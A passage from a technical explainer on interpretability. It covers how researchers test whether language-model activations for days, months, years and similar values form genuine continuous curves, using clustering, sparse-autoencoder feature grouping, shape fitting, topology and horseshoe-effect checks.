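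If we apply this definition directly to the distances, the week becomes seven overlapping pairs, with each day in two of them. At the looser threshold of 1.6 on the circle of radius 1, it becomes seven runs of three consecutive days. Neither grouping cuts the week at an arbitrary point, and the overlaps preserve the order of the days. The two bridged clusters become five groups in a row: one cluster with its nearest bridge point, three pairs of neighbouring bridge points, and the other cluster with its nearest bridge point. A loop is easy to tell from a row, but temperatures or years would also form a row, so overlap alone doesn't identify a false chain.

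Before forming the groups, Gama and colleagues add random noise to the distances many times and cluster each noisy copy with an ordinary hierarchical method. For each pair, they then take a weighted average of the thresholds at which it joins across the copies. If the ordinary method is single linkage, this restores some of the information it discards, because the ends of a long chain depend on several noisy links and so join later on average than neighbours do.

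A researcher can also test a group by deleting activations and checking whether the rest stay linked. Deleting any one of the four bridge points leaves a gap of two units and splits the bridged pair. Splitting the circle of 44 requires two separate gaps wider than 62.8°. Each gap requires seven consecutive deletions, so at least 14 activations must be deleted. If each activation has a 10% chance of deletion, the bridge breaks in at least 34% of trials (1 − 0.9⁴), while the circle has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of splitting.

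This comparison works because the circle has many samples everywhere. Deleting Monday and Thursday splits the ring of seven centroids. Unlike a loop, an open scale breaks at a single gap, so if it has only one sample for some intermediate value, deleting that sample splits it just as deleting a bridge point would. A break under deletion is therefore a reason to read the deleted texts. The case for a false chain is good if they are all ambiguous, but poor if they are ordinary mentions of a rare value.

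### Rare values look like gaps

All these repairs except overlap treat a sparse stretch as a sign of a boundary, which can fail badly for numbers. People write 10 and 15 more often than 11, 12, 13 or 14, since round numbers are convenient for estimates and prices. Suppose a sample contains 20 sentences with the number 10, 20 sentences with the number 15, and one sentence for each number in between. Suppose the model's activations for consecutive numbers lie one unit apart along a line, and those for the same number lie within 0.2 units of each other. The activations then form the same pattern as the bridged pair, with two dense clusters and four single points between them.

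Every method that separated the two senses of *bank* also separates 10 from 15. The neighbour count drops 12 and 13, SL*(1) leaves out all four numbers in between, and deleting any one of the four splits the scale. Adjusting the density threshold may not help, since a threshold low enough to keep a rare number can also keep the activations that link two common meanings.

A researcher can correct for this by sampling evenly, for instance by collecting 20 sentences for each number from 10 to 15. If the sparse stretch fills up, it was sparse because people write those numbers less often. But adding sentences in the same way would also connect the two senses of *bank*. A researcher could write 20 sentences in which the word leans slightly towards money, 20 in which it leans towards neither sense and 20 in which it leans towards the river. With enough such sentences, every method in the table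 would put both senses in one group.

Sampling values evenly allows a fairer comparison, because the researcher chooses the values before looking at the activations. The researcher can then predict in advance that activations for sentences about 12 will fall between those for 11 and 13. For the *bank* sentences, the only order anyone could predict is a scale of confidence about the word's meaning, from certainly money to certainly river.

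## Joining sparse-autoencoder features that cover one curve

Grouping centroids only works for values a researcher already has in mind, such as the seven days. To find curves that nobody has listed in advance, researchers group the directions in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This adds the risk of mistaking one feature for several, on top of the existing risk of merging separate features, because an SAE tends to cut a curve into pieces before any grouping begins.

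### How sparsity cuts a curve into pieces

An SAE has two parts. The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, usually adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. This gives a long list of numbers, z, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number in z by its own direction, a vector as long as x, and adds up the results to make a copy, x̂. One entry of z together with its direction is an SAE feature. It may correspond to only one value, or a short range of values, of a feature in the language model. Training minimises

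|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many SAE features at once, and λ sets the balance. A count is hard to minimise directly, so most SAEs use a smoother penalty, such as the sum of the entries, or keep only the k largest entries (a TopK SAE).

Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Entries of z can't be negative, so an SAE centred on the circle can rebuild every point exactly with four directions: right, left, up and down. Nearly every point then needs two SAE features. With more directions, evenly spaced, the SAE could use only the nearest one for each point, with a small error. If the spacing is δ radians, the average squared error is at best (1 − sin δ / δ) / 2. The table gives the total loss with λ = 0.1.

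| Directions on the circle | Two active, exact copy | One active, approximate copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

With four directions, the exact copy has the lower loss. When there are eight or more, the loss is lower if each SAE feature covers a short arc by itself, which is called tiling.

Engels and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained small SAEs on points from a circle. An SAE with two directions used both for every point and added a constant to centre the result. An SAE with ten directions spread them around the circle, and only some were active for each point. They note that no choice of directions is more natural than another, so two SAEs can divide the same circle in different places.

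An SAE that puts many directions on one common curve may have too few left for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this would happen. They assume the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when the SAE gives it n directions. If β is smaller than α, the number of features an SAE of size N finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range of their rough estimates, an SAE ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features, so about 97 million directions went to the manifold.

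Those estimates of β come from hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two SAE features per dimension, probably one each for the positive and negative directions of each axis. They consider this case more realistic, partly because the weekday circle in GPT-2 also varies in radius. They leave open the extent to which real SAEs cover a single shape with many features.

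### Linking directions that point the same way

Engels and colleagues designed a procedure to put the pieces back together:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary directions.
2. Link the pairs and remove every link whose similarity is below a threshold T.
3. Treat each connected component as a group.
4. Run activations through the SAE, set every SAE feature outside the group to zero, and rebuild each activation from the group alone. Skip inputs on which no member of the group is active.
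5. Plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Look for a circle or another shape by eye, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

The fourth step removes much of the text's other meaning. Steps 2 and 3 are single-linkage clustering stopped at a fixed threshold, so the method relies on chaining, in which two dissimilar directions can join the same group through similar directions between them. For example, with T = 0.5 and 24 directions evenly spaced on a circle, opposite directions share a group despite a cosine of −1. An online explainer, *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models*, wrongly states that all vectors in a group have a cosine above T. The method does guarantee that two directions in different groups have a cosine below T.

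The procedure works only if the SAE has learned closely spaced directions along the whole curve. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages using two directions for a whole circle, so a large SAE will probably learn many directions, close enough together to be linked. At T = 0.5, neighbours may be at most 60° apart, so an evenly covered circle needs at least six directions. A more compact solution with four directions has cosines of 0 and −1, so the procedure would leave all four unlinked. A component that all the days share would raise these cosines and might keep the group together, but the procedure would miss a four-direction circle centred on the origin.

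The researchers first tried the approach on artificial activations from two circles in perpendicular planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. This was an easy test because every point had the same radius, only one circle was active at a time, and the researchers set the number of groups to two.

In Mistral 7B, they grouped the 65,536 directions of an SAE for layer 8 by linking each direction only to its two nearest neighbours, with a threshold of 0.5. This gave about 2,700 groups with between 2 and 1,000 members. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and found circles for the days and the months, but no other obviously interesting shape that was clearly irreducible. The weekday circle also had a region for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, so the group included more than the seven day names.

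For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, which divides the graph into a fixed number of groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Unlike single linkage, it does not join every chain into one group, but it can still group directions that resemble each other only through intermediates. They divided about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups, looked at roughly 500 of them, and found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century.

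The searches found three clear circles in about 500 groups and two in about 2,000. Ranking the groups by separability and mixture would have shortened the search, since it put all three GPT-2 circles in the top 30. But the researchers had already found these circles by eye, and the ranking depends on how the two scores are combined. When they sorted the groups by each score separately and combined the positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. They don't know whether the low yield means such features are rare, most need more than two dimensions, or the grouping misses them.

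As in any chaining method, the groups depend on the threshold. When Engels and colleagues varied it for Mistral 7B, low values merged everything into one group and high values separated every direction. The weekday group appeared only in between, over a range they considered reasonably stable. They recognised it by comparing each result with the weekday group they had already found, which isn't possible for an unknown curve.

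Changing the number of nearest neighbours made little difference to the weekdays, but it could matter on a curve with many near-duplicate directions. If three almost parallel directions cover Monday and each links to its two nearest neighbours, they link only to each other. Monday is then disconnected from the other days unless a direction for another day links to it.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

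Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve or surface. In capture, the same small group of SAE features represents every point, and their directions span only the dimensions that the shape needs. For example, a circle has one coordinate but needs two dimensions, so two directions can capture it if a constant offset is added. In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the shape, and few are active at once. In dilution, several features are active at every point and the active set changes gradually along the curve, so many features cover each stretch but no small group covers the whole. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

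To see when each occurs, they made artificial activations from known shapes. They used eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) in six versions each, and placed these 48 manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points from four of them, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs, each with 512 directions and a limit of between 3 and 25 active features. Low limits led to shattering, high limits to dilution, and capture worked best with a limit of around four.

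Even in the best case, the SAE features can't have fully captured the manifolds. The eight types need 21 dimensions in total, counting one for a line segment, so four random manifolds need 10.5 on average, while four active SAE features can span at most four. The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect, because its 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions altogether, just under the 128 available. Bhalla and colleagues call it superposition when the manifolds need more dimensions than the space has, and many researchers think that language models exceed that limit by a wide margin.

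They also trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For each known manifold, such as temperature or colour, they picked SAE features one at a time, always choosing the feature that explained most of what the earlier picks had left unexplained. The fit kept improving well after they had picked more features than the manifold needed dimensions. They concluded that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

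Michaud and colleagues had looked for signs of heavy tiling in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. If many directions lie close together on one curve, most should have a nearly parallel neighbour, but few did. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 directions had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE where they checked these cases, the neighbour was never active on any of the more than 250 million tokens tested. This doesn't contradict the Llama result, because evenly spaced neighbours on a circle centred on the origin reach a cosine of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With seven, the cosine would be 0.62, so a weekday circle in seven pieces would not show up in this test.

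An SAE feature can respond to scattered points on a curve instead of one short stretch. For calendar years, most of the Llama SAEs had some SAE features for the last digit, which respond to years such as 1903, 1913 and 1923, and others that carried information about the decade. The last digit and the decade are statistically independent in a sample that covers every year of a century equally, so if the model also represents them separately, the separability test would count them as two features.

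Different SAE features responded most strongly to different days. This would happen whether or not the model represents anything between the days, because an SAE can also reconstruct seven separate points sparsely by using one feature for each day. A correctly joined group of features can therefore still represent discrete states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded for the weekdays.

### Grouping by which SAE features are active together

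In a shattered curve, SAE features that belong together are rarely active together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group them by how their activity depends on each other, whichever way the dependence runs. They record each SAE feature on each input as s = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j )

The second sum runs over all pairs. The number h_i accounts for how often SAE feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij describes how i and j depend on each other when all the other SAE features are held fixed. If J_ij is zero and the states of the other features are known, knowing whether i is active gives no further information about j. An ordinary correlation can't isolate this dependence, because two SAE features may be correlated only through a third.

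With the others held fixed, the coupling for a pair is

J = ¼ ln[ (both active × neither active) / (only i active × only j active) ]

where each term is a number of inputs. Suppose two SAE features are each active on 20,000 out of a million tokens.

| Tokens on which both are active | J | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +1.14 | often active together |
| 400 | 0 | independent |
| 4 | −1.16 | almost exclude each other |

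A strongly negative coupling can indicate a shared curve because a feature usually has one value at a time. If the current token is "Monday", the SAE feature for Monday is active and the one for Thursday is not. Positive couplings indicate capture, in which all the SAE features in the group are active together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ignore the sign and look for groups with large absolute couplings. They use the Louvain method, which finds groups whose members are more strongly linked to each other than their total link strengths would predict.

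The sign then helps show how the SAE has divided the curve. They average the signs of all couplings within a group. The average is near +1 for capture, near −1 for shattering, and in between for dilution. Suppose 24 SAE features cover a circle, and each has positive couplings only with its immediate neighbours. Then 24 of the 276 pairs are positive and the rest negative, so the average is −0.83. If each feature covers a wider arc and has positive couplings with six neighbours on either side, 144 pairs are positive and the average is 0.04. The result changes from shattering to dilution even though the circle and the number of features stay the same.

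To compare methods, Bhalla and colleagues took the top three SAE features for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and calculated five measures of similarity between all nine features. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one SAE feature is active given that another is) separated the three sets most clearly. Cosine similarity of the directions and correlation of activation strengths did not recover the sets.

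This small test probably puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the top three directions were selected one at a time, as in the earlier experiment, the selection favoured directions that added something new, so the three would tend to point different ways. The comparison also left out the other directions on each manifold, which could have served as links in a chain. The result shows that cosine similarity can miss members of the same manifold, but it doesn't overturn the circles that Engels and colleagues found by linking all the directions. They expected a large improvement from combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often SAE features are active together.

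The Ising method found groups of features without being given target concepts. In one of the Llama SAEs, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not known about, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

### Exclusion without a shared curve

A negative coupling alone is weak evidence of a shared curve. An SAE feature for German prose and one for Python code will rarely be active on the same token, yet German and Python aren't positions on one scale. TopK SAEs add another source of exclusion because they allow only a limited number of features to be active on each token. Bhalla and colleagues don't test whether their method joins unrelated features that exclude each other.

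For rare SAE features, exclusion is also hard to detect. If two features are each active on 100 out of a million tokens, they would coincide 0.01 times on average by chance, so finding no coincidences is almost no evidence of exclusion. It is much stronger evidence within a set of inputs where one of several values has to apply. For example, in a set of 7,000 tokens that name a day, with 1,000 for each day, the SAE features for Monday and Thursday would coincide about 143 times if they were independent, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that they exclude each other. There is no similar set for German prose and Python code, because most texts are neither.

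Two of the earlier examples would pass even this stricter test, because exclusion shows at most that the members are alternatives. In sentences about kitchen utensils, the SAE features for *fork* and *knife* would exclude each other at the word that names the utensil, but utensils have no order. At the word *bank*, an SAE feature for the lender and one for the riverside would probably exclude each other in most sentences, so the Ising method could join the two senses even without an ambiguous sentence to link them.

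The pattern of couplings can add evidence of order. On a tiled curve, neighbouring SAE features overlap where their stretches meet, so their couplings should be positive or only weakly negative, while distant features should exclude each other. For the days, this pattern should also wrap around from Sunday to Monday. Unordered alternatives would not produce this pattern, but a completely shattered curve would not either, because even neighbouring features on it never overlap.

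In that case the directions are more useful than the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues check each candidate group by running principal component analysis on its entries in z and looking for a sharp drop in the variation explained after the first few components. Suppose exactly one of seven SAE features is active on each input, and all seven are active equally often and at the same strength. The table shows how much of the variation the first two principal components explain.

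| Group | Entries of z | Activations rebuilt from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days, directions evenly spaced on a circle | 33% | 100% |
| Seven unrelated alternatives, directions at right angles | 33% | 33% |

The entries of z look the same in both cases because they contain no information about where the directions point. Rebuilding the activations, as in the fourth step of Engels and colleagues' procedure, separates the two groups. This step can't help with a group of only two SAE features, such as the two senses of *bank*, since any two points lie on a line.

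Bhalla and colleagues call grouping SAE features after training "a workaround, not a solution". They say it is unreliable because SAE features that respond to several things blur the pattern of which features are active together. Shattering and capture both give clear groups, but dilution, which they found in Llama, does not.

Repeating the analysis with another SAE can at least show whether a curve depends on how one SAE divides it. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that their responses to points on a known manifold matched well, even though their individual directions matched poorly. The pieces are therefore likely to change from one SAE to another, but a group is more credible if the activations rebuilt from it keep the same shape and order.

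## Reading the circular shape of days, months and years

After rebuilding activations from a group of SAE features, researchers usually plot the activations to see their shape. In these plots, days, months and years appear in calendar order around a ring or along a curve, in several models and at several layers.

| Values | Where they appear | Shape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | GPT-2 small (layer 7) and Mistral 7B (layer 8), rebuilt from SAE features | ring | Engels and colleagues |
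| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 small (layer 7), rebuilt from SAE features | curve bent towards a ring | Engels and colleagues |
| Days | Mistral 7B (layer 30), at the day in "Two days from Monday is" | ring | Engels and colleagues |
| Months | Llama 3 8B (layer 5), at the month in "Four months from January is" | ring | Engels and colleagues |
| Months | Gemma 2 2B, last token of "The month of the year is January" | closed loop | *Symmetry in language statistics* |
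| Years 1700–2020 | Gemma 2 2B, last token of "In the year 1776" | open curve | *Symmetry in language statistics* |

Other words can land on a ring too. In Mistral 7B, tokens such as "winter" fall between December and January.

Modell and colleagues scaled the Mistral activations to length 1 and plotted them in three dimensions. The day and month rings weave through the third dimension rather than lying flat. To order the years in GPT-2, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 along the links. This order matched the calendar almost perfectly. They chose ten because it was the smallest number that kept all the years connected, so their method guaranteed an unbroken chain but not the calendar order, which is a finding about the model.

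### From activations to a picture

Many plots start from centroids, the average activation for each day, which remove most of the variation between sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that single activations scatter around their day's position with a standard deviation of twice the ring's radius, so the seven clouds overlap heavily. The average over 400 independent sentences scatters by only 2 / √400 = 0.1 of the radius, so the seven centroids still form a neat ring. Seven centroids can't show whether any activations lie between the days. A centroid can also lie where no activation does. For example, averaging activations for the two clear senses of *bank* gives a point in the empty space between them.

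The next step is usually principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean before finding the directions of greatest variation. A two-dimensional plot shows two of these components.

The largest component may be unrelated to the calendar. In the SAE groups, it usually reflected the feature's intensity, and the ring appeared in the second and third components. Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone because the ring's radius grows with intensity. In their arithmetic prompts, which differ only in the day or month and the number to add, the ring appeared in the first two components.

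The way a model splits text into tokens can also affect the shape. Gemma 2 2B reads years one digit at a time, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other because these years end in the same two digits. A method that links nearby activations could therefore connect years a century apart.

### Fitting a shape chosen in advance

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a proposed shape instead and measure how well the activations fit it. Their method has four steps:

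1. Give each activation x a label y. Dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December.
2. Choose a shape by writing down the distance d that it implies between any two labels. For a circle, d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference between the labels. This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1.
3. Find the linear map W that minimises Σ ( |W(x_i − x_j)|² − d(y_i, y_j)² )², summed over all pairs.
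4. On activations not used in step 3, compute the stress, Σ ( |Wx_i − Wx_j| − d(y_i, y_j) )² / Σ d(y_i, y_j)². A perfect fit has a stress of zero.

They compared seven candidate shapes: a line, a half circle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of clusters that are all equally far apart.

None of these candidate shapes distinguishes a continuous ring from ordered discrete values. If we label the seven days 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on, the formula for a circle gives distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 between days that are one, two and three days apart. Seven tight clusters evenly spaced on a ring have the same distances, so they fit the circle with zero stress. They fit the "cluster" shape worse, with a stress of about 0.09, because that shape requires Monday to be as far from Tuesday as from Thursday. If the circle fits better than the clusters, the values are ordered, but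 there may be nothing between them.

With only seven values, a good fit may not establish the order of the days. Unless the seven centroids lie in a space of fewer than six dimensions, some linear map can send them to any seven positions, including a ring with the days shuffled. New sentences about the same seven days would fit that ring too. Dates allow a stricter test, because a researcher can find W from some dates and check where the others land. However, Tiblias and colleagues did find high stress when they randomised the labels.

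Their prompts describe three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and end with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". They labelled the activation at the last token with the correct person's date. A circle fitted best in models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). But when the cue was about who was born in a particular season, or about temperature, the same dates formed clusters in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

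These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the date is the same whichever cue follows, and the change from circle to clusters must happen at later tokens. The same model can so arrange dates continuously in one place and by category in another, and any claim about their shape has to specify the layer, the token and the question.

The evidence for a single best shape is weaker than it looks in the plots. Tiblias and colleagues report that the stress scores of different shapes were often very close, and repeated cross-validation did not settle every tie. After 500 rounds of resampling, one shape came out reliably ahead on each task, though perhaps by a small margin. They suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once. They also found that durations fit a logarithmic line best, but warn that the labels they used were themselves spaced logarithmically.

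They then added random noise to the activation at the date in the first layer. Accuracy fell even when they added noise only to two dimensions found by their method, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on information in that two-dimensional subspace. This experiment doesn't test whether the model treats a point between two dates as an intermediate date.

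### Why seven days make a circle

A ring follows from a very simple assumption, that the similarity of two days depends only on the number of days between them. Suppose it is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Monday's similarities to the seven days, from Monday to Sunday, are

1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6

Tuesday's row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. A matrix built this way is called circulant.

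Principal component analysis depends on the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector here is a pattern of seven numbers, one per day, that the matrix multiplies by a constant (the eigenvalue) without changing its form. For a circulant matrix with symmetric similarities, these patterns are waves. Take a cosine wave that goes round the week *k* times, with the value cos(2πkj/7) on day j. Multiplying it by the matrix adds up the wave's values on all the days, weighted by similarity. The day before and the day after have equal weights, and

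cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos(a) cos(b)

so each such pair contributes a multiple of the wave's value on day j. The same holds for the days two and three steps away, and for sine waves. The eigenvalue is therefore

λ_k = 1 + 2 [ 0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7) ]

| Wave | Eigenvalue | Share of variance once the mean is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.00 | removed |
| Once round the week (sine and cosine) | 1.43 each | 72% |
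| Twice round | 0.32 each | 16% |
| Three times round | 0.25 each | 12% |

Subtracting the mean removes the constant wave. The two largest components are then the cosine and sine that go round once, so day j has the coordinates

0.64 × ( cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7) )

where 0.64 is √(2 × 1.43 / 7). These are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. The only input was a table of similarities between seven days, so the circle needs no value between Monday and Tuesday.

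However, the calendar order depends on the graded similarity. If every pair of days had a similarity of 1/3, all six waves would have the same eigenvalue, so any two components would hold only 33% of the variance and nothing would make the calendar order appear.

A flat ring also distorts the similarities behind it:

| Days apart | Cosine with all components | Cosine in the flat ring |
|---|---|---|
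| 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 3 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

The right-hand column would be the same for any similarities that make the slowest wave the largest. In this example, neighbouring days would look about twice as similar as they are. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports a related distortion in an idealised 150-dimensional example, where similarity is high only between nearby points on a circle. Keeping only the top five eigenvectors widens the band of high similarity and adds ripples on either side.

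### Where the similarities come from

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces these similarities to how often words occur together. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them near each other and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. The relevant quantity is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ( ½ (P_ij + P_i P_j) )

Each entry of the matrix M measures how often two words occur together compared with chance. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Earlier work showed that static word embeddings approximately encode the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the part of M covering the months is circulant and their embeddings form a ring. The proof covers word embeddings, not transformers, but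 the predicted shapes match the activations of Gemma 2 2B well.

The theory also explains why the curves weave. If similarity falls exponentially with distance around a ring of many items, the formula for the wave sizes gives the slowest pair of waves at most 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance. Faster waves account for the rest and bend the ring out of the plane of the slowest pair.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the months on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average value of M for each interval between months accounted for 87% of the variation across pairs. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The typical step between months was 31° in one plane and 66° in another, close to the 30° and 60° expected for waves that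 complete one and two cycles a year.

Similar circles appear for the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, where the predicted and actual positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 per chord. Bach's notation has no pitch between C and C sharp, so these circles come from separate items.

The months form a ring even without data from sentences that mention two of them. In one of its Wikipedia experiments, *Symmetry in language statistics* set M to zero for every pair of months, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a ring in the right order. Many other words carry information about the time of year because their use is seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

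This result gives some support to treating the months as values of one feature, since a single variable, the time of year, accounts for the behaviour of many words. The time of year is continuous in the world and in the theory's equations, but a model could learn the ring from word counts without representing 10 January differently from 20 January.

### A circle made from present and absent words

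Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a circle in data with no intermediate values. They turned passages from Wikipedia into lists of 10,000 ones and zeros, each recording whether a particular common word was present. January appeared with February and December more often than with August. Principal component analysis of the twelve month columns produced a circle before they trained any network.

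They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. The directions it learned for the months also formed a circle. With more words than dimensions, directions have to overlap, so one word's presence affects the estimates for others. This interference, which researchers have usually treated as noise, can help when words tend to appear together. For example, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is often in the same list.

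Whether the circle appears also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues varied this number while using the same artificial data, which had twelve features correlated in a ring. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, and those with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction at right angles to the others, and the circle disappeared.

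They call these features presence-coding and contrast them with value-coding features, where a linear map can read a number from the activation. Their example of value coding is a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so correlations in the data could not have produced a circle. The network formed one because it calculates with sines and cosines. Accuracy stayed at 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions and fell to 3% when they removed them.

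Weekdays in a language model could involve both mechanisms, since their names follow a calendar pattern in text and some models can add days to a date. Even clear evidence of value coding would not show that the representation is continuous, because the inputs to modular addition are whole numbers and the network never has to represent a value such as 3.5.

### What order and graded similarity establish

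Calendar order is good evidence that the values belong on one scale. Seven items can be arranged around a ring in 6! / 2 = 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random ring has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. Picking the best of the six planes formed by pairs of the first four components raises that chance to at most 1 in 60. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so a coincidence is very unlikely even with six planes to choose from. These odds apply only to unsupervised plots, where the labels aren't used to find the ring.

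Graded similarity means that, besides being in order, nearby values are more alike than distant ones. A researcher should check this using all the components, because a flat ring produces its own pattern of similarity. If the values show both order and graded similarity, they are not an unordered set like the kitchen utensils.

A continuous feature and a set of ordered discrete values would both produce a ring with the same order and grading, so the ring doesn't distinguish between them. The ring also doesn't show that later layers use the order. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn against inferring meaningful continuity from a smooth fitted curve.

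### Loops in topology

Persistent homology, a method from topology (the study of connections and holes), can be used to test for a ring. It links all points within a distance *t* of each other, fills in every triangle whose three sides are linked, and records the values of *t* at which each loop appears and disappears. Researchers usually treat a loop that lasts over a wide range of *t* as part of the shape, and a brief one as noise.

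Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 pass this test easily. The loop appears at 0.87, when neighbouring days link. At 1.56, days two apart also link, but the new triangles, such as Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday, lie along the edge and leave the middle open. Any triangle around the centre must include two days that are three apart, and these don't link until 1.95, so the loop lasts until then.

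| Points on the circle | Loop appears | Loop disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| 44 | 0.14 | 1.76 |
| Filled circle | 0 | 1.73 |

Gaps make the loop appear later, at a distance equal to the widest gap between neighbours, and this delay is the clearest sign of them. A researcher would still have to decide how wide a gap is too wide, and whether more text would fill it. Like the separability and mixture indices, the method ignores labels, so it can't confirm that the points are in calendar order.

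### Horseshoes

A curve can also appear when the values lie in a simple row. This is known as the horseshoe effect, and it arises when similarity is only local, so that all distant pairs look about equally different. Suppose seven items stand in a row with the same similarities as before, 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and zero for items more than three steps apart. If each item is a vector of length 1, neighbours are 0.89 apart, while the two ends are only 1.41 apart, which is 1.6 times as far instead of six times. A straight line can't match these distances. The first two principal components, which hold 68% of the variance, give these positions:

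| Item | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 0.59 | −0.50 |

The row now forms most of a ring, with a gap between items 1 and 7. The bend does not represent a second variable, and the items are not cyclic.

Researchers in other fields have long known this effect, which psychologists call the Guttman effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) describes a Belgian study that recorded whether ecological factors were present in squares of land 10 kilometres wide. The squares formed an "extraordinary horseshoe", and their order closely followed altitude.

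A plot that shows a horseshoe can also leave out a variable. *Manifold learning* (2023), a review of methods for finding curves and surfaces in data, gives the example of a long, thin rectangle. Its second component can be a faster wave along the length, so the plot shows a curve but not the width. If activations for years also varied slightly with something else, such as the kind of event described, a two-dimensional plot might not show it.

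The activations for the years of the twentieth century probably form a horseshoe. Engels and colleagues describe them as circular, but 1999 is not followed by 1900. The theory in *Symmetry in language statistics* predicts an open curve for a sequence of years, and its Wikipedia embeddings show one, with kinks around the two world wars.

A researcher can tell a ring from a horseshoe by comparing the gap between the ends with the gaps between neighbours. In the example above, the ends are 1.17 apart in the plot and neighbours are 0.35 to 0.56 apart, so the shape is a horseshoe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the step from Sunday to Monday is about the same size as the other steps, so the days form a ring.

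## Checking for activations between the named values

The shape of a ring or a horseshoe depends only on where the named values lie, so it can't show what lies between them. A researcher can check by running the model on inputs that should have intermediate values and recording where their activations fall. For example, the activation for "very late on Monday" should lie between the centroids for Monday and Tuesday if the weekday ring represents continuous time, but stay near the Monday centroid if the ring consists of seven discrete states.

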